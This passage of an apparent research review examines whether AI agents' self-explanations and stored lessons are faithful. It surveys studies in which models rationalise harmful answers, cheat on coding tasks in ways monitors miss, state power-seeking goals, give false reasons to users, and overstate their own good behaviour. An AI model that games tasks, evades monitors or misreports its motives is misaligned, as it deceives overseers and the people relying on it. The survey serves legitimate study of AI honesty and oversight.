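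Their reasoning differed much more. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon." The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification, apparently treating the request as an ordinary optimization problem. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the change, because reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore their refusals. An agent with well-trained principles may therefore write more excuses than one without them, because it has more rules to explain away.

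Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, which is closer to what agents do. The character-trained models learned to cheat there too. On one of two benchmarks, monitoring models caught the character-trained models' cheating less often than the original model's. This was apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot, so better excuses may not have contributed.

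The researchers then tested whether training a model on the reasons behind its rules helps. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, another said that the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and a third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. The three resulting models were about equally harmful and about equally likely to argue that the harm rule didn't apply. When asked about using stolen credit cards, the model with bare rules wrote that this was crime but not violence, the model with assigned rules called it "non-lethal crime," and the patriotic model wrote that the user only wanted an analysis. A model can evidently learn an elaborate reason for a rule without following the rule much more reliably, though Khursheed and colleagues ran character training only once for each constitution.

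One experiment in the same work may come closest to showing a trained disposition followed by an explanation after the fact. Before any training in misbehavior, the researchers had the three models choose between pairs of cheeses and then asked them why. All three almost always chose the listed cheese. The model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the patriotic model cited benefits to America. Training had rewarded both for giving these reasons.

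The model with bare rules had no such reason to give, and mostly gave others. In one exchange, it said it preferred Monterey Jack to Époisses because Monterey Jack is mild, slightly sharp, and melts beautifully. But Monterey Jack had the same qualities before the training, when the original model rarely chose the listed cheeses. The explanation leaves out the training, which is what had changed.

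One exchange can't establish how common this is. A model's explanation can also be accurate, since "my constitution says so" is roughly correct for the model with assigned rules. The patriotic explanation is harder to assess. Further reinforcement learning often eroded the models' preference for America, while their preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived. If the patriotic model followed this pattern, its taste in cheese didn't depend on loyalty to America, even though it gave that as the reason.

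Training can also teach reasons by example. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), a Llama model initially defended its choices by citing transparency and professionalism. After fine-tuning on norm-breaking examples, it justified concealing things by citing loyalty to the user and the risk of a backlash. The training data contained reasons of this kind, so the model may just have copied them. But copying can't explain every case. Khursheed and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which Chua, Betley and others fine-tuned models on malicious examples that contained no reasoning. The models still rationalized their misbehavior when the researchers switched reasoning on.

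### One lesson is one draw

A model samples the lesson it writes, so it could have written a different one from the same log. This matters more when the sampled lessons differ more from each other.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, measured this kind of disagreement by putting 175 questions to each model 20 times. Many concerned the model itself, such as whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended. The researchers chose clear questions that were high-stakes or had an obviously good answer, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference would excuse a contradiction. Another model then sorted the 20 answers into groups so that nobody could sincerely hold positions from two different groups. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the spread is

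H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

and e^H gives the effective number of positions. Twenty compatible answers give 1, and an even split between two incompatible positions gives 2.

Sixteen commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. Models given narrow fine-tuning, further training on one kind of example, did worse. The worst, a version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, averaged about 2.4.

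When the researchers asked this model about unintended goals, its stated goal in one sample was to gain maximum power and influence, even if that meant acting selfishly. In another, its stated goal was to make the world a better place, with the explanation that doing the right thing sometimes requires breaking the rules. Graham and colleagues suspect that the original model's training toward harmless behavior still has an effect and, combined with the new tendency, produces nice-sounding reasons for bad behavior.

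If this model wrote lessons, it might admit the real reason for its behavior in one and make an excuse in another, and the agent's memory would keep whichever it happened to write. Sampling several lessons from the same log would reveal the inconsistency. But consistent lessons could still be false, because a model can give the same wrong reason in every sample.

This may not fully apply to ordinary agents. The commercial models kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The insecure-code model's score on grade-school math had also fallen from 94% to 78%, so some of its contradictions may reflect general damage. When Graham and colleagues mixed innocuous data into the training of two models with a political slant on economics, those models became as consistent as the original. This suggests that the inconsistency comes at least partly from the narrowness of the training, not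 only from the trained disposition.

### Naming a bias and still showing it

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, DeepSeek V4's self-critical explanations showed that a model can name a bias and still have it. The models had to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and DeepSeek V4 attributed it to an adult in 38 of the 42 sessions in which it saw the texts with no background information. It matched 23% of all the answers correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, and its average stated confidence was 88%. No other model was less accurate or more confident.

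GPT-4o did almost as badly as DeepSeek V4, with 25% correct at 86% confidence, but far fewer of its explanations mentioned stereotyping (2 of 114). Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly, and 18 of its 96 explanations mentioned stereotyping. Among these models, how often a model's explanations mention stereotyping is a poor guide to how biased the model is.

The rationalization view predicts that a model will blame something in the situation. DeepSeek V4's explanations name a disposition instead, and in that respect they count against the view. But the model had just learned the right ages, and anyone who knew it had mistaken a formal teenager for an adult could have suggested stereotyping. Of its 114 explanations, 108 also opened by thanking the user, which looks more like a polite formula than self-examination.

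The study also does not show that the diagnosis was useless, because each session was separate and the model never had a chance to apply what it had written. The result is a striking example, but it rests on only three short texts and measures confession by counting one word stem, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

### From explanations to lessons

None of these models was writing a lesson. There is some reason to expect lessons to blame the situation more than the model's disposition. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports that language models show a pattern familiar from social psychology: they tend to blame circumstances when explaining a failure in the role of the one who acted, and the actor's traits when explaining it as an observer. An agent writing a lesson is explaining its own run, so it would probably blame the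 deadline. However, if a change of role is enough to change the explanation, then shared weights don't determine which explanation a model gives.

Sometimes the motive comes from the context rather than the weights. The agents in *Trilemma* had no special training and learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague. Of the 135 agents on open-weight models that acted on this preference, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. In one variation, the agent could use a movable appointment as an excuse to avoid the colleague's meeting, but when the messages contained no such preference, it usually offered to move the appointment.

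A lesson written after such a run could name the real motive, because the log contains it. But the weights also affected how often the models used the excuse. With the preference present, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 8 of 10 runs and Kimi K3 in at most 2.

No published experiment appears to have trained a known disposition into an agent and then examined the lessons it stored. The evidence for the rationalization view is therefore indirect and comes from chains of thought and answers to direct questions. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found that agents with a harmful leaning stored notes that later runs acted on, but the leaning came from instructions the agents could read.

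*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closest to testing lessons against a known cause, which in this case was chance. In 256 invented tasks, a scripted agent used the more reliable of two tools, and the experiment assigned each run a success or a failure. Eleven models wrote lessons from these runs using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then saw the lesson, the previous run's result and both tools' track records, and chose a tool for the next run. After a chance failure, it chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note instead. Most of this effect came from tasks whose records didn't rule out a continuing fault, where switching tools is at least understandable.

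These lessons misled later runs even though no model had a trained preference for the worse tool. Part of the explanation may be that models are instructed to say what went wrong after a failed run, but these runs failed only because of bad luck. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction for successful and failed runs, and allowed the model to report that nothing needed to change, the rate fell to 3.1%.

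The effect still ranged from less than 10 percentage points for five models to 35 for the most affected, even though all the models had the same runs and instructions. Differences in their weights are the most likely reason. But each model read only its own lessons, so the models may differ in how they write lessons, how closely they follow them, or both.

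## The view that self-explanations carry real information about the model

An explanation can leave out a cause and still give its reader true information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this possibility by defining faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs.

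Suppose an agent writes in a lesson that it skipped its tests because the deadline was close. A reader who believes this will expect the agent to run its tests when it has weeks to spare. The explanation has helped the reader if the agent does run them, and misled the reader if it skips them anyway. Checking the reader's prediction amounts to a counterfactual test of the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues prefer this to hint experiments partly because it still works on models that ignore planted hints.

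### Measuring what an explanation adds

An observer who has seen one of a model's answers can often guess the next one without any explanation, so the measure has to subtract what the observer already knew. *Normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) does this and then divides by the improvement that was still possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

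Suppose an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 85% to 94% is also nine points, but it gives an NSG of 0.60 because only 15 points were left to gain. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made the observer's predictions perfect, 0 means they didn't change accuracy, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

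The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit, or which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Each of the seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of similar cases. In the six datasets of personal records, paired cases differed in at most two details.

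For each pair of cases, the model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five predictor models then guessed how it would answer the second case, once after seeing only the first case and the answer, and once after also reading the explanation. A guess was correct if it matched the original model's answer to the second case.

The explanations of all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Very small models explained themselves worse than larger ones, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend.

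The explanations helped weaker predictors more. The two strongest predictors were already right almost 80% of the time and gained about 5 points, an NSG of just under a quarter. The three weaker ones gained 11 or 12 points, an NSG of about a third. Part of their gain came from predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same from one case to the next, the weaker predictors wrongly expected it to change 30% to 39% of the time, and the explanations roughly halved this error. An explanation could do that just by making the first answer sound firm, without naming the right cause, so a high NSG is weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than it appears.

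For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user helped the predictors more than the full chain of thought did, though it averaged 135 words and the chain of thought averaged 722. The predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the longer text, but condensing didn't destroy the useful information. This is relevant to lessons, which are also short accounts of much longer records.

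### When the stated principle fails

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. The share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. (This slightly overstates the harm, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation.)

Their main example is a dilemma they gave to GPT-5.2. A self-driving car can continue into a barrier, killing the four men on board, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The men and women have matching occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving, which would create a new hazard for people outside the car. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women and swerving would kill the men, GPT-5.2 swerved. Claude Opus 4.5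 made the same two choices, justifying the first by a principle against taking active measures to harm others.

Neither explanation mentions gender, and neither principle gives it any role. But each model answered each version only once, and a second answer might have been different. Across the whole study, though, chance doesn't account for most of the failures. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations.

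Sampling only one answer per case can also cause the opposite problem, where an accurate explanation gets no credit. In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the format required a choice. That may have been exactly right, but one answer isn't enough to show whether the choice was arbitrary.

The dilemmas were by far the worst dataset, with an average NSG of 6.0% across all models, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so readers would have done better without its moral explanations. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 9.4% and 2.9%. These results could suggest that explanations fail where the real reason would be objectionable.

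The results on the income questions suggest otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, but that a divorced Black woman with the same job didn't. It explained the first answer mainly by the woman's job as an executive and mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the dataset, however, changing a person's race, sex or age didn't make highly misleading explanations more common, while changing their education did. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words, and that concealment of bias plays little part. This seems right for the income questions but is less convincing for the dilemmas, which also differ from the other datasets in too many ways for their low score to be conclusive.

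### Swapping in another model's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
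|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One case shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had just joined the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stressed her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. In the second case, she had been there for three to five years and held a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would quit. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers in the second case when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

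The advantage is consistent, and a model's access to its own chain of thought can't fully explain it, since the Gemma 3 models show the same advantage without writing a chain of thought before answering. But the advantage is small, as explanations by an outsider who had merely reached the same answer provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from general knowledge of what tends to drive such answers, and only the small remainder might come from knowledge that a model has of itself.

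### Dispositions that models can name

A line of experiments that began in 2025 shows that a model can learn about itself from more than its context, which contradicts the modest version of the rationalization view.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option. In each training set the choices all went one way, and nothing in the examples labeled either option as risky or safe. The researchers then asked the models about themselves in fresh conversations, with none of the examples in view. In an exchange that appears in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the question is how the model would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and the answer is "Risk-seeking." The context contained no evidence for this, so the answer must have come from the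 weights. (A stricter control would also ask about AI agents in general, in case training had changed the model's picture of all of them.)

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B to look for the mechanism. They found that they could replace the fine-tuning with a single vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state at one layer. They trained the vector only on the choices, but adding it also changed how the model described itself. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning toward safe choices had added a direction that favored words such as "cautious," along with words for reducing and lowering in several languages.

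On this account, training pushes the model toward a general concept of risk or caution, which affects both its choices and how it describes itself. The model can therefore describe itself correctly without examining its own behavior. In this experiment, the report is true because the same weights produce both the choices and the description, although the rationalization view takes those shared weights as a reason for suspicion.

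The result is less robust for dispositions that depend on a trigger. Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and tested whether the models could report having a trigger. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemma, the model learned the conditional behavior almost perfectly but was worse at reporting it than before the training. Betley and colleagues had more success, so the failure isn't universal. An agent that drops its tests only under time pressure also has a conditional disposition, and its lesson would have to describe both the behavior and the condition.

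An accurate self-report in one area does not imply accuracy in others. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, report that this sort of self-description is easy to induce but specific to a domain, with separate internal representations for separate tasks. Even within risk-taking, a model's self-reports can differ from its behavior. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes internal directions that shift a model's risk-taking and different ones that shift how it describes its risk-taking. Some of the behavioral directions worked largely through cues such as picking the larger quantity. Such a direction could make a model act boldly without changing its self-description.

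### Preferences stated as numbers

"Risk-seeking" is a coarse label, and a model could hit on it by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much finer detail. They invented 100 decision-makers, gave them familiar names, and had each make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The options differed in five features, and each feature had a random importance score between −100 and +100. (Plunkett and colleagues call these scores attribute weights, but they are separate from the model's own weights.) With scores of +80 for natural light and −40 for floor area, Macbeth would favor small, bright apartments. An option's total was

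total = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

where ω is the importance of a feature and x is how much of it the option has, on a common scale. The decision-maker picked the option with the higher total.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker without ever showing them a score. They then used a new set of choices to estimate the scores the models were now using. These closely matched the intended scores, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and state only how heavily they were weighing each feature.

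The stated numbers correlated with the scores the models were using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without the fine-tuning, the correlations on the same questions were 0.10 and −0.01. The models couldn't have guessed the scores from common sense, because the scores were random, or worked them out from their choices, because no choices were in the context.

This is stronger evidence than the risk experiment that a report can carry detailed information from the weights. But GPT-4o's stated numbers account for less than a third of the variation in the scores it was using (0.54 squared is about 0.29). Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for decision-makers whose scores weren't in those examples. For preferences the models had before any of this fine-tuning, it raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71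 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning the models on choices may also have taught them to give matching descriptions, as Wang's vector did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that such reports may draw on a model's stored knowledge about itself, without any monitoring of a decision as it happens. The training also attached each set of preferences to a character, such as Macbeth, so the model may have learned something closer to a fact about that character's taste than a fact about itself.

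For lessons about an agent's general habits, it may not matter much whether the agent looks inward or draws on stored knowledge. If training left it with accurate knowledge that it tends to skip tests, a lesson based on that knowledge would be useful. The difference would matter for a lesson about one particular run, because an agent can know its general tendency without knowing whether that tendency affected the run.

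### Planting a thought and asking about it

The most direct way to test whether a model's reports follow its internal state is to change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey did this with *concept injection*. To get a vector for a word such as "bread," he recorded the model's internal state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its state on some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say yes, identify the concept coherently, and report the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text.

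Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on only about 20% of trials. It never claimed to notice an injected concept in 100 trials without one, so its successes weren't lucky guesses. In one failure, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept had affected its words even though it didn't report noticing it. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the setup and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

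Other researchers have reproduced the effect in models with public weights, including Qwen-32B in *Latent Introspection* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it mainly to a stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of better and worse responses. Noticing an injection and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms, so a model can correctly detect an injection but misidentify it.

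Researchers disagree about what the models notice. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept, with nothing injected into its internal state. Four open-weight models often reported these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. This suggests that they detect something unusual but don't specifically track their internal states. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

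Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a model explaining its past behavior. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread." When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it normally called the word an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had injected the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the reply, didn't have this effect. The model's answer about its intention depended on its earlier internal state and not just on the transcript.

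But when the model accepted the word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. A single self-explanation can therefore contain one part that depends on the model's actual state and another that the model invented, and a reader can't tell them apart from the wording. Similarly, an agent writing a lesson could correctly report that it meant to skip a test but invent the motive.

### From direct questions to an agent's log

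These experiments show that information about a model's dispositions can reach its reports. Betley and colleagues asked about the tendency itself, and Plunkett and colleagues named the five features and asked for a number for each. Agents writing lessons usually aren't asked such direct questions. An agent told to explain why a run failed, for example, isn't asked how it behaves when no deadline is close. Lindsey's drop from about 20% to 2 in 50 suggests that reports can depend heavily on whether the model is told what to look for. Builders could ask agents directly about their habits before asking for a lesson, but none of these experiments tested whether that would make the lesson more accurate.

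The behavior in the experiments was also simple. A preference for gambles is a single tendency with a common name, and even the random scores only had to be added up. By contrast, an agent's run can involve hundreds of steps, and the decision that mattered may have depended on several features of the situation at once. The prediction tests involved more complicated judgments, but each was made in a single reply. The models also wrote the explanation before the answer about half the time, so it could influence the answer, whereas a lesson is written after the run and can't affect it.

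Perhaps most importantly, the models in these experiments had no rule against taking risks or considering ceiling heights, and no training had rewarded them for hiding such preferences. Training that discourages a kind of report can make it less accurate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that training often teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction behind refusals in Gemma 3 27B, the model detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model therefore had some information about the injections that its training had kept it from reporting.

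Mayne and colleagues leave open how an incentive to misreport affects a model's explanations. The character-trained models that argued around their own rules had such an incentive, because reward depended on doing what the rules forbade. An agent whose instructions require tests but whose training rewarded speed has much the same incentive, and an NSG of 35% for judgments about heart patients and employees is little evidence of how far to trust that agent's lessons.

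## Whether a model knows its own causes better than an outside observer

An outside model can read an agent's log and guess, from how AI systems usually behave, that the agent skipped its tests because a deadline was close. If the agent's own lessons are no more accurate than such guesses, the agent is probably inferring its reasons in the same way. If they are more accurate, the agent has *privileged access*, an ability to report on itself that an outside observer with the same records would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can feel in themselves but have to infer in others from outward signs.

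The rationalization view predicts that a model has little or no advantage over an outside observer in knowing its own causes, while the view that self-explanations carry real information allows for one. A correct self-report doesn't prove this advantage. For example, Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* cites later work in which such reports followed the style of the text, which anyone can read, rather than the actual setting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

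### People and their observers

The comparison with an observer comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

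Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than remembering how they made it. If so, people should be right when the true cause is plausible, and strangers who guess the cause should be right equally often.

Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. Participants read a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her on four qualities, then said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who hadn't read the application estimated how much facts like these would affect the ratings.

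| Quality rated | Correlation between participants' and observers' accounts | Correlation between participants' accounts and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

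These correlations are less solid than they look because each compares averages for just five facts, and averages can hide individuals who knew their own reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objects that similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of insight, since a participant with real insight and an observer with a good theory would agree too. That could explain the results for intelligence, but it is harder to see how insight would lead participants to make the same mistakes as observers on the other three ratings.

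Nisbett and Wilson allow that people have one small advantage over outside observers in explaining their own behavior, which is that they know facts an observer may not. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests can at least check that their worst enemies weren't there. An agent has less of this advantage, because most such facts are in its log, where an outsider can check them too.

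### Two models trained on one model's behavior

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, adapted the comparison to language models. They recorded how one model, M1, responded to many prompts. They then fine-tuned M1 to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and fine-tuned a second model, M2, on the same facts about M1. Finally, they asked both models about M1's responses to new prompts:

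self-advantage = accuracy of M1 about M1 − accuracy of M2 about M1

If records of a model's behavior contained all the information the model uses to predict itself, an equally capable second model trained on those records should predict it just as well. In one comparison, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time.

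Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 simulates itself, working out internally what it would reply and then reporting the property they asked about. M2 can't do this because it doesn't have M1's weights. This is an advantage, but a model could predict its own reply without being able to identify what caused it. Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation would count as privileged access but doesn't require the model to monitor its own processing.

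The advantage had limits that matter for lessons. Without the fine-tuning, models scored close to the baseline. The method failed for long outputs, and an agent's run is a very long output. Llama's advantage also disappeared when the question was whether it would be sycophantic. Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, and the outsider with 76.5%. This question is one of the closest Binder and colleagues asked to a lesson's causal claim, because it concerns whether something in the context will sway the model.

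M1 might also do better simply because no other model resembles it as closely as it resembles itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this resemblance. The experiments compared models' stated judgments, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than resemblance alone would predict. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others, but attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions rather than to any explicit awareness of how they process information. If resemblance explains M1's advantage, a closely related model might write an agent's lessons as well as the agent itself.

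### Asking models about their general behavior

Lessons often contain claims about more than a single reply, such as that the agent skips tests under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models have this broader kind of self-knowledge. They ran twelve models (counting three leading models twice, with and without reasoning) through nine evaluations of behaviors including sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as an agent.

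Each evaluation measures a behavior under many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rate in each condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean they did not help tell conditions apart.

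In one example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time, and it predicted the same rate for a capable AI assistant in general. The average behavior of the other models correlated with Llama's actual rates at 0.37, while Llama's own predictions correlated at only 0.20, even after it was given the exact questions from the evaluation.

Averaged over models and evaluations, the results were:

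| Information supplied | The model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured behavior in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (an outside analyst with the same history) |
| The exact questions from the evaluation | 0.24 | 0.28 (asked about AI agents in general) |

More information generally helped, but asking a model about itself didn't. With the exact questions in view, the advantage of asking about AI agents in general over asking about the model itself was not statistically significant, so the two approaches are better described as equally good.

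The analyst's result is the most relevant to lessons, because an agent writing a lesson also works from a record of its behavior. The analyst was a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, and its lead was statistically significant, though it may have been better at analysis than some of the models it studied. But Blandfort and Pawar also report that the models did no better when they read their own history than when they read another model's, so the useful information was in the record itself.

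They also compared each model's answers with the behavior of all the models. The answers correlated with the model's own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. In another of their tests, the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). The first comparison is fairer because averaging many answers removes noise, which would help even if every model had some private knowledge.

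A model may fail a test of self-knowledge because there was little specific to that model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each behavior was model-specific. For the evaluation of academic ability, the share was only about 4%, since models largely find the same subjects hard, so a failure there is not very informative. A failure is more informative for rule-breaking by agents, where the share was as high as 97%.

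On two evaluations of agents, models did better when asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than when asked about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But the average of the other models' answers about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so each model's answers still weren't specific to that model. These models saw only the start of each task and had to forecast a long interaction, whereas an agent writing a lesson can see the whole run.

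Blandfort and Pawar found, however, that a model's predictions about the exact questions still added a little information after they accounted for how other models behave (partial correlation 0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could come from self-knowledge or from a sensible reading of the questions that the other models did not share.

Asking in the first person did reliably make the predictions more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the academic evaluation, where a high rate is desirable, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, which makes it more tentative than their main findings. If this bias carries over to self-written lessons, agents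 will understate how often they skip tests. The leading models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

### Explaining a single computation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a much larger self-advantage on narrower questions. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict the result, including what the new answer would be, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same facts about Qwen.

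On new questions, Qwen's predictions were entirely correct 83.4% of the time and Llama's 58.1%. Without the training, Qwen's were entirely correct 8.9% of the time, and it predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it would change in about half.

This is direct evidence about the kind of claim found in lessons, because each prediction is about what would have happened without a particular influence. But self-simulation could explain this result too. Qwen can predict its answer without the hint by working out its own answer to the question, whereas Llama has to predict another model's answer.

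Li and colleagues also tested knowledge of the model's internals. In one task, Qwen completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while they replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a sentence about Rome. Qwen predicted the exact effect on its own output in 64.0% of cases, and Llama predicted the exact effect on Qwen's output in 54.1%.

In another task, models described what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B represented. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, with 77.0 for Llama-3-8B and 77.1 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers trained a component to translate the 8B model's internal states into the 70B model's format. So one model can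 explain another's features well, but only if the two represent things in a similar way.

Other comparisons have given mixed results on whether the advantage is general. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for ordinary explanations, and *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports one for a trained model explaining its current behavior. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no advantage when two small models learned to predict their own and each other's behavior.

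### Questionnaires

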